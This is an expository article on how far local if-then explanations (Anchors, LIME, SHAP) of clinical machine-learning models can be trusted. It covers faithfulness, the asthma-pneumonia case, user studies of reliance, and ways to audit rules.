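A precision of 95% is an average over everyone who satisfies the rule, and a clinician usually knows more about the next patient than whether she satisfies it. On the invented ward, the one patient who satisfies "raised lactate and diabetes" but is not flagged is under 65 and breathing normally. If the next patient is also under 65 and breathing normally, the model will not flag her, so the 95% figure does not apply to her.

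*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) formalizes this point by counting an explanation as informative, roughly, if it narrows down how the model could behave. A rule with 100% precision is informative about any model. A rule with lower precision is not informative about decision trees of unlimited size, because a large enough tree can put exceptions to the rule anywhere, including at the next patient. If the tree's size is limited, an imperfect rule is informative. A hospital that knows its model is simple can therefore infer more from a rule with 95% precision than one that knows nothing about its model.

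Patients who don't satisfy a rule are just as easy to misjudge. "Raised lactate and 65 or over" covers 32 patients on the ward, but the model flags 44. A clinician who treated everyone else as low risk would overlook 12 flagged patients. Clinicians who remember rules from several patients may also find that two rules give the next patient opposite labels. Siala and colleagues found such conflicts for every model and dataset they tested. Where the model is available, running it on the next patient is safer than applying the last patient's rule.

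### Plausible rules and faithful rules

Clinicians can judge whether a rule makes medical sense, but they usually can't tell whether it is faithful to the model. The two properties are independent, so a rule can have both, only one, or neither.

| Faithful to the model? | Medically plausible? | Example | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Raised lactate and 65 or over, therefore high risk | The clinician understands the model correctly, although its prediction may still be wrong |
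| Yes | No | History of asthma, therefore lower risk of dying from pneumonia | An expert questions the rule and may find a fault in the model |
| No | Yes | Raised lactate and diabetes, therefore high risk | Nobody has a reason to question the rule |
| No | No | Born in spring, therefore low risk | The team may look for a fault that the model doesn't have |

An unfaithful but plausible rule is hard to detect because it agrees with what the clinician already believes. Such rules are probably common, since a proxy is often medically related to the feature it stands in for, which makes the rule sound sensible.

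Ucuzal and Kıvrak rely on plausibility when they write that the consistency of SHAP, LIME and Anchors increases confidence that their model has learned "clinically coherent patterns". They cite the prominence of CA125 and HE4 as support, but the anchor they print contains neither.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example of a faithful but implausible rule comes from a mid-1990s project that Caruana and colleagues describe. It aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

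The team was also testing a less accurate model made of readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. When asked, the project's doctors said this was probably a true pattern in the data, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Doctors considered pneumonia so dangerous for people with asthma that they usually sent them straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk of death below that of other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in slides from a talk that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner.

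The rule correctly described both the model and the records. It was dangerous only because the hospital planned to use the model's predictions to decide whom to send home. Patients with asthma, labelled "low risk", would have missed the treatment that had made their risk low.

The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, although it could not read them to check. It could have repaired this fault, for example by removing asthma from the data, but it decided against using the networks because they might contain other faults that nobody had noticed. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the team could see and change its weight for asthma. When Caruana and colleagues later trained their readable model on 9,847 patients from one of the project's datasets, it learned the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with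 chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patterns have the same cause.

The asthma case, often used to argue for explanations, only partly supports local rules. The asthma rule was necessarily faithful because it was part of the model that made the predictions. If an explainer had produced the same rule for a neural network, the team would not have known whether the network used asthma. Because 89% of patients in the readable model's dataset survived, a rule for "low risk" could have reached high precision with an irrelevant condition. An explainer might also never have mentioned asthma. For a 30-year-old with asthma, it could have printed "age under 50 and normal blood pressure, therefore low risk", which would not have raised concern.

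### What a rule is still useful for

A rule can help a clinician find errors in the data even if it is not very faithful to the model. If a rule for a 46-year-old includes "age over 65", the clinician can see that the record is wrong, whether or not the model used age. A rule can also reveal values that mean something unexpected. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or that someone had assumed it was normal. Caruana and colleagues noticed this because the model's graph for heart rate had a strange shape. A clinician could make the same discovery after seeing "heart rate below 40" in a rule for a patient with a normal pulse. However, a rule can expose errors only in the features it names.

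A rule can also show that the model has too little data on patients like the one being assessed. The pneumonia model's risk estimate fell for patients over 100, probably because its training data included very few people that old. The rule "age over 100, therefore lower risk" would make most doctors suspicious. An explainer that divides ages into four equal groups couldn't produce that rule, because its highest group might begin at 80.

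The strongest argument for rules over feature weights is still that a reader can check which patients a rule covers. Alibi's documentation warns that very local explanations can make people overconfident about similar cases, and presents coverage as Anchors' solution. For the ovarian cancer model, a clinician can see that the rule for patient 127 doesn't apply to someone with a sodium of 138. The SHAP weight of −2.51 for patient 127's AFP doesn't show which other patients it applies to.

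## What happened when clinicians and other users were shown rules?

In experiments with students and lay people, rules helped readers predict a model's output in the cases the rules covered, but it's unclear whether they helped in other cases. Rules also made people follow the model's advice more often but didn't improve their decisions. A misleading set of rules persuaded law students to trust a model that others rejected after seeing how it worked. There is less evidence from clinicians, and most experiments with them used highlighted diagnoses or images instead of if-then rules. Those experiments don't show what clinicians do with a rule that misdescribes the model.

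### Trust, reliance and accuracy

An explanation can change how people feel about a model without changing what they do, and can change what they do without making them right more often. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a model will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is behaviour, meaning how far the model influences a person's answer. A common measure of it is the weight of advice:

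weight of advice = | final estimate − first estimate | / | model's estimate − first estimate |

Suppose a nurse puts a patient's risk at 30%, sees the model's estimate of 70%, and changes her answer to 60%. She has moved 30 points across a 40-point gap, so her weight of advice is 30/40, or 0.75. She has relied heavily on the model, whether or not she would say she trusts it. Her accuracy improves only if the true risk is closer to 60% than to 30%, but she may feel more confident either way.

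Predicting the model's output is a separate skill, which researchers call simulatability. A clinician who knows exactly when a poor model will flag a patient may still do best to ignore the model.

### Predicting a model from one or two rules

Ribeiro and colleagues tested Anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. Each student looked at ten of a model's predictions without explanations, then tried to predict its output for ten new people. The student tried again after seeing one explanation, and again after two. The explanations were anchors for one dataset and LIME's feature weights for the other. The researchers told the students to answer only when they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

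The last two columns below multiply the published averages, so they are approximate.

| Dataset | Explanations seen | Cases answered | Correct, of those answered | Correct, of all cases | Wrong, of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 44% | 36% |
| Income | One LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 61% | 28% |
| Income | One anchor | 43.1% | 100% | 43% | 0% |
| Income | Two LIME | 78.5% | 89.9% | 71% | 8% |
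| Income | Two anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | 54% | 8% |
| Rearrest | None | 63.5% | 83.1% | 53% | 11% |
| Rearrest | One LIME | 55.4% | 98.1% | 54% | 1% |
| Rearrest | One anchor | 24.6% | 97.8% | 24% | 1% |
| Rearrest | Two LIME | 63.1% | 72.9% | 46% | 17% |
| Rearrest | Two anchors | 45.4% | 95.8% | 43% | 2% |

After seeing one anchor for the income model, the students made no mistakes but answered fewer than half of the cases. They got about as many right as they had with no explanation, so the anchor mainly stopped them from guessing. With LIME, they gave more correct answers on the income data, but also many more wrong ones after a single explanation.

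The students' behaviour with anchors is probably safer for a hospital, because a clinician who is unsure can run the model on the next patient, while one who is confidently wrong has no reason to check. On the income data, students also predicted faster after seeing one anchor (13 seconds per prediction) than after seeing one LIME explanation (28.5 seconds). Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors.

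The experiment tests whether people can apply a rule that agrees with the model, so a spurious conjunction such as "raised lactate and diabetes" could do just as well.

### When people had to answer every time

Students in that study could skip any case their rule didn't cover, but Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, required an answer for every case. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 responses about models of income and of film reviews.

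In one of Hase and Bansal's two tests, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. Hase and Bansal also chose cases so that the model was right only half the time, because otherwise people could score well by guessing the true answer without thinking about the model.

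On the income data, participants were right 70.7% of the time before seeing explanations. Anchors raised this by 5.0 percentage points across both tests combined (95% confidence interval −3.6 to 13.6), and LIME raised it by 11.3 points (2.4 to 20.1). On film reviews, the gains were 1.7 points for anchors and 1.0 for LIME, neither statistically significant. LIME was the only method that clearly helped, and only on the income data, where the difference between it and anchors was well within the margin of error.

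A narrow rule can't raise overall accuracy by much. If a rule covers a quarter of the cases, and a reader gets 95% of those right but stays at 71% on the rest, her overall accuracy is 77%, a gain of six points that a study of this size could easily miss. The result for anchors is therefore compatible with the high precision that Ribeiro and colleagues found when students could say "I don't know".

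In Hase and Bansal's other test, people saw an explanation of the model's output for one case, then predicted its output for an altered version. In one item, the model had labelled a film review positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". The altered review said "teary" instead, with two other words changed, and the model labelled it negative. The rule no longer applied, so it didn't help people predict the new label. Across all explanation types, only seven of 13 responses to this item were correct.

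Clinicians would face the same problem whenever they asked how the model would respond to a change in a condition that the rule names.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. On the income data, anchors averaged 4.99 and LIME 5.36. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points, so the ratings did not reliably indicate whether an explanation had helped. Hase and Bansal caution that they have not shown that the ratings are unrelated to whether an explanation helps.

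### Following insulin advice

The most relevant medical experiment with rules used lay people. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) asked healthy Dutch adults to imagine that they had type 1 diabetes and had to choose an insulin dose. An invented computer adviser recommended a higher or lower dose than usual, based on factors such as exercise, sleep and temperature. One group saw rules, another saw similar past situations, and a third saw no explanations.

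The rules stated where the advice would change, for example "below 10 degrees, a lower dose; above 30 degrees, a normal dose". The adviser followed fixed rules that the researchers had written, so these explanations gave its real thresholds. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to faithful rules.

In the first experiment, 45 people worked through 18 situations with the adviser and then 30 new ones without it. For each new situation, they predicted the advice and named the factor that would decide it. People who had seen rules were significantly better at naming the factor, but not significantly better at predicting the advice. The group without explanations already named the factor correctly nearly 70% of the time.

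They still felt they understood the adviser better than the group without explanations did. Across all participants, this feeling had almost no correlation (−0.007) with success at predicting the advice. Several people said afterwards that the explanations were hard to apply to new situations.

The second experiment tested how another 45 participants used advice that was right only two-thirds of the time, because the adviser had slightly wrong thresholds for three factors. For example, it recommended a change for more than 20 minutes of exercise, when the correct threshold was 17. During 18 practice trials, participants learned after each decision whether they had been right. In the 30 test trials that followed, they saw the advice with or without an explanation and made their own choice.

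People followed the advice more often when it came with a rule or an example, but they didn't make significantly more correct decisions. Suppose a hypothetical participant chooses between two doses 30 times, and the recommended dose is correct 20 times. Without explanations, she accepts 18 of the correct recommendations and rejects six of the ten wrong ones, so she follows the advice 22 times and makes 24 correct decisions. With explanations, she accepts all 20 correct recommendations but rejects only four wrong ones, so she follows the advice 26 times and still makes 24 correct decisions.

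The evidence that rules increased reliance is weak. The *p*-value was 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 cutoff, and van der Waa and colleagues obtained it after excluding one person in the rule group who had followed the advice only a third of the time. The evidence that examples increased reliance is much stronger (*p* < 0.001). Real patients might respond differently, since they know more about insulin and have more to lose.

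### Rules that hid race and gender

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) tested whether people would approve a model they ought to reject. The researchers first asked 47 law students which facts a model should use when it advises judges on bail. The students most often objected to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

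Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two features the students wanted. They also produced three sets of if-then rules that imitated the model, choosing which features each set could include. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of the rule sets, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Names race and gender | Names jail and court record | Agreement with the model | Would deploy the model |
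|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First rule set | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second rule set | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third rule set | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Trust was highest for the rule set that was wrong about all four of these features. The rule sets agreed with the model on 97% to 99% of cases, so a student who checked only agreement would not have noticed the errors. Lakkaraju and Bastani had also told everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

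Only about ten students saw each version, but chance would very rarely produce a gap as large as 9% versus 88%. The more important limitation is that these rules described the whole model, whereas a local rule explains one prediction. The students were also deciding whether to approve a model, not how to treat a patient.

The same error could arise in a hospital without anyone intending to deceive. Lakkaraju and Bastani's rules could leave out race because other features served as proxies for it. If two rules are equally precise, one using race and the other blood pressure, an explainer that picks between them at random will sometimes show the blood pressure rule and make the model look more acceptable than it is.

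Six other participants used an interactive tool that let them ask for different explanations, such as how the model treated people of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. This result is encouraging, but the group was too small to show that the tool works.

### Health workers and a heart attack warning

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, tested Doctor XAI, which derives its explanations from rules about a patient's visits. Participants saw the patient's past diagnoses as dots rather than an if-then rule. Blue dots marked the diagnoses that influenced the prediction, and yellow dots marked missing diagnoses that would have changed it. A short written summary appeared underneath.

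The analysis covered 28 health workers recruited online, including 20 nurses and five doctors. Each read a patient's history and estimated the chance of a heart attack in the near future, then saw the model's prediction and gave a second estimate. They did this for two similar patients, once with an explanation and once without.

The health workers relied on the prediction more when it came with an explanation, with a median weight of advice of 0.31. The model predicted a heart attack in every case, which counted as an estimate of 100%, so someone with this weight of advice whose first estimate was 40% would raise it to about 59%.

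Panigutti and colleagues used only patients whose heart attacks the model had predicted correctly. Moving towards the model's prediction was therefore always right, so the experiment can't distinguish good judgment from a general tendency to accept explained advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the same limitation because it also used only correct advice.

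### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough scrutiny. Panigutti and colleagues cite earlier work in which clinicians took less initiative when they had automated advice, or accepted incorrect diagnoses from AI. They also describe algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency to give a computer's advice too little weight. An explanation could in principle help with both by giving clinicians a reason to accept good advice and a way to spot bad advice.

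*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of experiments with clinicians, found that incorrect advice lowered their performance. The correctness of the advice and clinicians' existing attitudes to AI had the most consistent effects. Explanations, which researchers also often studied, had less consistent effects. Only five studies measured clinicians' performance, attitudes and decisions together. The others leave some doubt about why performance changed, since a clinician can do badly by following wrong advice or by rejecting right advice.

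Some evidence favours explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes an experiment that gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations. Clinicians scored better with explanations than without on accepting the correct recommendations and rejecting the incorrect ones. In the same review, 11 studies reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. In three of those, reliance was still sometimes associated with over-reliance or a related bias, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

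Time may matter for rules too, because a reader has to think about a rule to notice what it leaves out. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* suggests that some health professionals need substantial time to understand a model, and lists participants rushing through the questionnaire as a limitation.

Jabbour and colleagues (JAMA, 2023) tested whether image explanations would protect clinicians from a deliberately biased diagnostic model, and found no clear protection. This result only partly applies to rules, because a highlighted area of an X-ray leaves the clinician to work out what the model responded to, whereas a rule names the feature. If a model diagnosed pneumonia in everyone over 80, the rule "age over 80, therefore pneumonia" could expose the fault immediately, but a rule that named a plausible proxy for age would hide it.

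### More confidence without more trust

The study by Nicolson and colleagues is useful because it measured most of these outcomes in the same clinicians. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. They judged 65 images without help, 65 with the model's estimate, and 65 with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanations were not rules but heatmaps and parts of training images that the model treated as similar.

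| Measure | No model | Model's estimate | Estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| "I trust the algorithm", from 1 to 5 | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

Appropriate reliance means relying on the model when its estimate is better than the clinician's own and not relying on it when its estimate is worse. The small rise in confidence was the only statistically significant change after the explanations. With ten participants, the study could have missed moderate effects on the other measures.

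Individual results also varied widely around the averages. One participant agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some participants made larger errors with explanations than without them.

Clinicians who said that the explanations had helped them tended to be the ones who improved. In the studies by Hase and Bansal and by van der Waa and colleagues, by contrast, people's own ratings were a poor guide to their performance. But Nicolson and colleagues asked the clinicians only after they had finished, and nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as the clinicians' age or experience, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital couldn't use this finding to decide in advance which staff should see explanations.

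The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates. Nicolson and colleagues point out that sonographers don't train to estimate age by eye. In ordinary practice, clinicians may know more relative to the model than they did in this study, and may have better reasons to disagree with it.

An earlier experiment with 35 neurosurgeons had a similar result. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of imaging studies, the neurosurgeons' accuracy on 25 brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the model's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced it. In both studies, about 85% of the total improvement came with the prediction alone. Participants in both studies saw the explanations last, so practice could account for some of the remaining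 improvement.

A 2024 review by Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, also found mixed evidence on whether explanations produce an appropriate level of trust. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* summarises the review as finding that clear and clinically relevant explanations can raise trust, while confusing or demanding ones can lower it or have no effect. An explainer that prints a short rule for one patient and a rule with 11 conditions for the next might therefore raise a clinician's trust with the first rule and lower it with the second.

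### Unfaithful explanations and clinicians

No published experiment seems to have varied the faithfulness of rules shown to clinicians. Lakkaraju and Bastani did something close to this with law students. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar test with clinicians, but its explanations listed each feature's contribution to a recommended insulin dose rather than rules.

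The researchers created faulty explanations for ten cases by shuffling the contributions so that they belonged to the wrong features. Clinicians chose a dose without help, then with the model's recommendation, and finally with both the recommendation and the faulty explanation. Nobody told them the explanation was wrong. The researchers compared the effects of correct and faulty explanations using a score that combined dose accuracy with the clinician's confidence. This score is hard to interpret because a faulty explanation might raise confidence without improving the dose.

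Experts also checked the shuffled explanations to make sure none matched a rare but plausible clinical situation. This makes the faulty explanations easier for an attentive clinician to notice, so the test doesn't cover the more dangerous case of an explanation that is wrong about the model but makes medical sense. A test of that case could give some clinicians "raised lactate and 65 or over" for our patient on the invented ward, give others "raised lactate and diabetes", and compare their decisions.

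## Which checks and alternatives reduce the risk of a misleading rule?

The most useful check on a rule is to change the patient's features one at a time and see how the model's predicted probability changes. A rule that cites the wrong feature can pass every check that uses only past records. Some explainers give stronger guarantees, but each removes only some of the errors described so far, and most need longer rules, more computing time or a second model. A hospital can avoid much of the problem by using a model that people can read, although the rules inside such models need checking too.

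### Auditing "65 or over and diabetes"

It is easiest to judge an audit by testing it on a rule whose faults we already know. The rule "65 or over and diabetes, therefore high risk" includes a feature that the invented ward model does not use and omits raised lactate, which the model always requires. Its precision was 96% on the ward that admits older diabetics mostly when their lactate is raised. Suppose that ward has 400 patients.

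| Group | Patients | Flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 65 or over, diabetes | 50 | 48 |
| 65 or over, no diabetes | 100 | 50 |
| Under 65, diabetes | 50 | 12 |
| Under 65, no diabetes | 200 | 30 |

We begin by comparing the rule with the empty rule, which has no conditions and so covers every patient. The model flags 35% of all patients and 96% of those who satisfy the rule, so the rule easily passes this check. The comparison catches rules that look precise only because the predicted label is common. In *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, Fernandes and Rocha (2026) ran Anchors on a very imbalanced credit-card dataset. The resulting rules averaged 0.19 conditions, so at least 81% of them had none. Beating the empty rule doesn't show that a rule contains the right features.

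The second step is to measure precision again on records the explainer did not use, and to report the number of patients covered and a confidence interval. If the model flags 47 of the next 50 older diabetics, precision is 94%, with a 95% interval from 83% to 99%. That interval is too wide to confirm or refute a precision of 95%, but the result makes luck an unlikely reason for the rule's success. This check can't detect a proxy that also holds among the new patients, so records from another hospital are a harder test.

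Next, we delete each condition in turn. Without diabetes, the rule covers 150 patients and its precision falls to 65%. Without age, it covers 100 patients and its precision falls to 60%. Both conditions look essential, although the model ignores diabetes. Deletion can still identify redundant conditions if we retest after each removal. For example, we can drop either age or breathing from "raised lactate and 65 or over and fast breathing", but not both.

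The rule has now passed every check that a hospital could run with only its records and the model's past labels. The fourth step, which requires access to the model, is to change each of the patient's features, including those the rule doesn't name, and record both the probability and the label. Suppose the version of the model that flags patients at 20% or more gives everyone it doesn't flag a risk of 5%. Our patient has all four features.

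| Change to our patient | Estimated risk | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | High |
| No diabetes | 90% | High |
| Under 65 | 21% | High |
| Normal breathing | 21% | High |
| Normal lactate | 5% | Low |
| Under 65 and normal breathing | 5% | Low |

Removing diabetes, which the rule includes, changes nothing, while a normal lactate reverses the label even though the rule doesn't mention lactate. The probability also shows that age and breathing each account for a large part of this patient's risk, which isn't visible from the label alone.

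Changing one feature at a time can miss features that substitute for each other, as the last row shows, so it helps to change pairs too. With 30 yes-or-no features, that takes 30 single changes and 435 pairs, which most models can process quickly. A measurement such as lactate needs several trial values, since one small change may not cross the model's threshold. We should also repeat the test on other patients who satisfy the rule, because diabetes might matter only in combination with something this patient lacks. If a change creates an impossible patient, the result describes how the model calculates risk but may not apply to real patients.

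The fifth step is to rerun the explainer with new random seeds. A condition that appears in only some runs is suspect, but one that appears in every run may still be wrong. An explainer that searches fixed records without random sampling would return "65 or over and diabetes" every time. For such a method, we can redraw the records at random with replacement and search again. If each redrawn set had 50 older diabetics, the rule would reach 95% precision in about two-thirds of the sets, so it would look fairly stable even though it is wrong about the model.

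Finally, we explain the patient's near neighbours, including those with the other label. One neighbour might be another older diabetic who is also breathing fast but has normal lactate. She satisfies the rule but isn't flagged. The explainer might well return "normal lactate" as the reason for her low risk, which would point to the condition missing from our patient's rule. This step depends on how we measure closeness and on whether such a neighbour exists. If every older diabetic in the records had raised lactate, only the artificial changes in the fourth step would reveal the fault.

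### Why the probability matters

Yao, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Confident Black-Box Predictions*, point out that rules fitted to labels can change when the cutoff changes, even though the model stays the same. On the original ward, "raised lactate and 65 or over" covers 32 patients, 18 with an estimated risk of 21% and 14 with an estimated risk of 90%. The rule's precision is 100% with a cutoff of 20%, but falls to 44% with a cutoff of 25%.

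Their alternative ranks all patients from lowest to highest predicted probability and looks for rules whose patients rank highly on average. If a rule covers the patients ranked 14, 15, 16, 18 and 20 out of 20, their average rank is 16.6 out of 20, a score of 0.83. Yao and colleagues prove that this score equals the rule's average precision for "high risk" over all possible cutoffs, so a convenient cutoff can't make a rule look good. The score doesn't remove proxies, because older diabetics would still rank highly on the second ward. The method also describes groups of confident predictions, so it can't replace an explanation for one patient.

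### Realistic samples and sufficient rules

An explainer can avoid impossible patients by drawing its cases from a model of how features occur together. The hospital must then build and check that second model, which is hardest for rare combinations because few records contain them. Such sampling also preserves proxies, as with the realistic digits in the GANchors experiment, so "65 or over and diabetes" would pass again on the second ward.

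*Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* also keeps the real links between features, but avoids generating patients. Its starting point is the same-decision probability of a set of features *S*:

SDP(*S*) = P( *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) | *z* has the same values as *x* for every feature in *S* )

The method searches for the smallest set with a probability of at least 90%. It can also explain a numerical prediction by calculating how often the outcome stays within a chosen distance of the original.

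Few records match a patient exactly on several measurements, so Amoukou and Brunel estimate the probability with a random forest. The forest is trained on all the features, but for each set *S*, a case goes down both branches wherever a tree splits on a feature outside *S*. The estimate comes from the training records that reach the same leaves as the patient. Suppose a tree for the original ward splits on lactate, then age, then breathing. If *S* contains only lactate, the patient is grouped with all 50 people who have raised lactate, 44 of whom are flagged, so the estimate is 88%. If *S* also contains age, the group shrinks to 32, all flagged, and the estimate is 100%.

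To turn the set into a rule, the method widens each exact value into a range, using the forest's cut points instead of preset bins. Every combination of values inside the ranges must reach 90%. Anchors requires only a good average over the whole rule, so a rule can include a subgroup of up to 5% of the cases it covers where the model always gives the other label. On the US health survey, the method's rules covered an average of 41% of unseen people, compared with 31% for Anchors, and agreement was similar.

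Amoukou and Brunel prove that their estimate approaches the true probability as the data grow, under certain assumptions. One is that the outcome has a continuous distribution, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover yes-or-no risk labels. Another is that the forest divides patients ever more finely, which affects rules that contain proxies. If the forest never splits on diabetes, it treats "65 or over and diabetes" as "65 or over", so the estimate on the second ward is 65% and the spurious rule correctly fails. If the forest does split on diabetes, the estimate moves towards the true 96% and the rule passes, so a more accurate estimate can give a worse account of the model.

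Searching every possible feature set is also impractical. With 30 features there are about a billion sets, so the method searches only among the ten features that the forest uses most often, which leaves 1,024. A feature outside those ten can't appear in the rule, even if it was decisive for one unusual patient.

### Guarantees from a solver

When the model's formula is available, a program can find a rule that no possible patient contradicts. Fernandes and Rocha do this for linear models. Suppose a model computes

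score = 4 × lactate + 2 × age + 1 × breathing + 0 × diabetes − 5

where each feature is 0 or 1, and flags anyone whose score is above zero. Our patient scores 2. If we fix none of her features and assume the worst about all of them, the score could be as low as −5. Fixing lactate at its real value raises this minimum to −1, and fixing age raises it to 1. Lactate and age therefore guarantee the label. Adding features in order of how much they raise the minimum always gives the shortest such explanation, and diabetes can never enter because it raises the minimum by zero.

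Fernandes and Rocha compared this method with Anchors on ten datasets, three of which appear here. The figures are averages for cases the model classified.

| Dataset | Features in the data | Features in the exact explanation | Features in the Anchors rule | Time, exact | Time, Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima (diabetes) | 8 | 4.17 | 2.49 | 1.64 ms | 502 ms |
| Heart disease | 13 | 7.15 | 2.63 | 1.64 ms | 1,099 ms |
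| Breast cancer | 30 | 1.69 | 2.05 | 1.60 ms | 6,526 ms |

The guarantee made explanations much longer on two of the three datasets. On a spam dataset with 57 features, the exact explanations needed 28, too many to be practical at a bedside. The guarantee also covers only exact values, so if an explanation includes a lactate of 3.0, it doesn't apply to a patient at 3.1. Fernandes and Rocha leave extending it to ranges for future work.

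Some of an explanation's length may come from ruling out impossible patients, because the method lets every feature vary independently. As when checking rules, we can have the solver ignore patients who contradict known facts, such as that no outpatient is on a ventilator. Then, if the model flags only inpatients on ventilators, "on a ventilator" is enough to explain a flag, and the explanation can leave out "inpatient". A clinician still needs to approve each added fact.

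The speed in the table depends on the model being linear. Allowing a few exceptions, as Izza and colleagues do, shortens exact explanations but makes them even harder to compute in general. They found practical methods for decision trees and some other simple families of models. A hospital with a large neural network can't assume that either kind of explanation can be computed in time for a ward round.

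### Combining evidence from many patients

A hospital needs only a log of records and labels to find rules that hold across all past predictions, as in the method of Rudin and Shaposhnik, so it can use them even with a vendor's closed model. On the second ward, this method would reject "65 or over and diabetes" because of the two older diabetics whom the model didn't flag. However, a rule that holds for all past records may not hold for new ones. If a rule has no exceptions so far but its true exception rate is 1%, there is a 63% chance of at least one exception among the next 100 patients who meet its conditions. The hospital would have to recheck old explanations as new records arrive, and decide what to tell a clinician who has already acted on one that no longer holds.

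*CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) combines local explanations into a set of rules for the whole model. It starts with the feature weights from a tool such as LIME or SHAP, lists the features with more than a negligible weight in each case, and looks for combinations that recur. For each combination, it finds the smallest set of ranges that contains the matching cases, and splits that set if it also includes too many cases with another label. It then selects a small number of the resulting rules that together cover the cases.

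Müller and colleagues tested CFIRE on 700 neural networks, 50 for each of 14 datasets. CFIRE failed to produce a usable rule set for 13 of the networks. Anchors, limited to the same number of rules, failed for 564, mostly because its rules left out at least one label. With no limit, Anchors failed for 65 but needed more than twice as many rules on average. On a breast cancer dataset, CFIRE used 3.3 rules and scored 0.88 on a measure that combines agreement and coverage, while unlimited Anchors used 12.9 and scored 0.93. CFIRE was also 3 to 113 times faster on 13 of the 14 datasets.

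A smaller set of rules is easier for a hospital to audit, and CFIRE's ranges don't extend beyond values seen in the data. But any errors in the feature weights carry over into its rules. For one network that predicts whether people will donate blood, weights from LIME produced a rule for donors that used the time since the last donation and the amount given, while weights from another tool, Integrated Gradients, produced a rule that used only the amount. The two rule sets were almost equally precise, at 0.911 and 0.904. CFIRE chooses between such sets by how well they match the model's labels, and a gap of 0.007 is no basis for deciding which features the network uses.

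### Replacing the black box

Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019) that hospitals and courts should use readable models instead of explaining black boxes. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, while users of an explanation that is wrong for 10% of cases can't tell which 10%. She also argued that readable models need not be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful features. In one of her examples, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

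Her first argument is weaker against local rules than against a simplified copy of the whole model. The rule "raised lactate and 65 or over" guarantees the label for every patient who satisfies it, without reproducing the rest of the model. But we know this only because we can see the formula, and a hospital that can see and understand its model's formula is already following most of her advice.

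An explainable boosting machine is a later version of the readable model that Caruana and colleagues trained on pneumonia patients. Both add up separate scores for features and pairs of features, so a clinician can see exactly how much lactate added to a patient's score without a second model to approximate the first. In the 2015 tests on pneumonia and readmission, the earlier version ranked patients about as well as random forests and boosted trees.

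A rule ensemble gives each rule a weight and adds the weights of the rules that a person satisfies. In *Learning Locally Interpretable Rule Ensemble*, Kanamori (2023) trained such models to use few rules for each prediction. In a demonstration on income data, the model used an average of 1.1 rules per person and was right 84.2% of the time, while an older method used 3.8 and was right 83.0%. Across five datasets, accuracy was comparable to that of random forests and other complex models. Training on the income data took about two and a half minutes, compared with ten seconds for the older method. Kanamori did not test whether people understood the explanations better.

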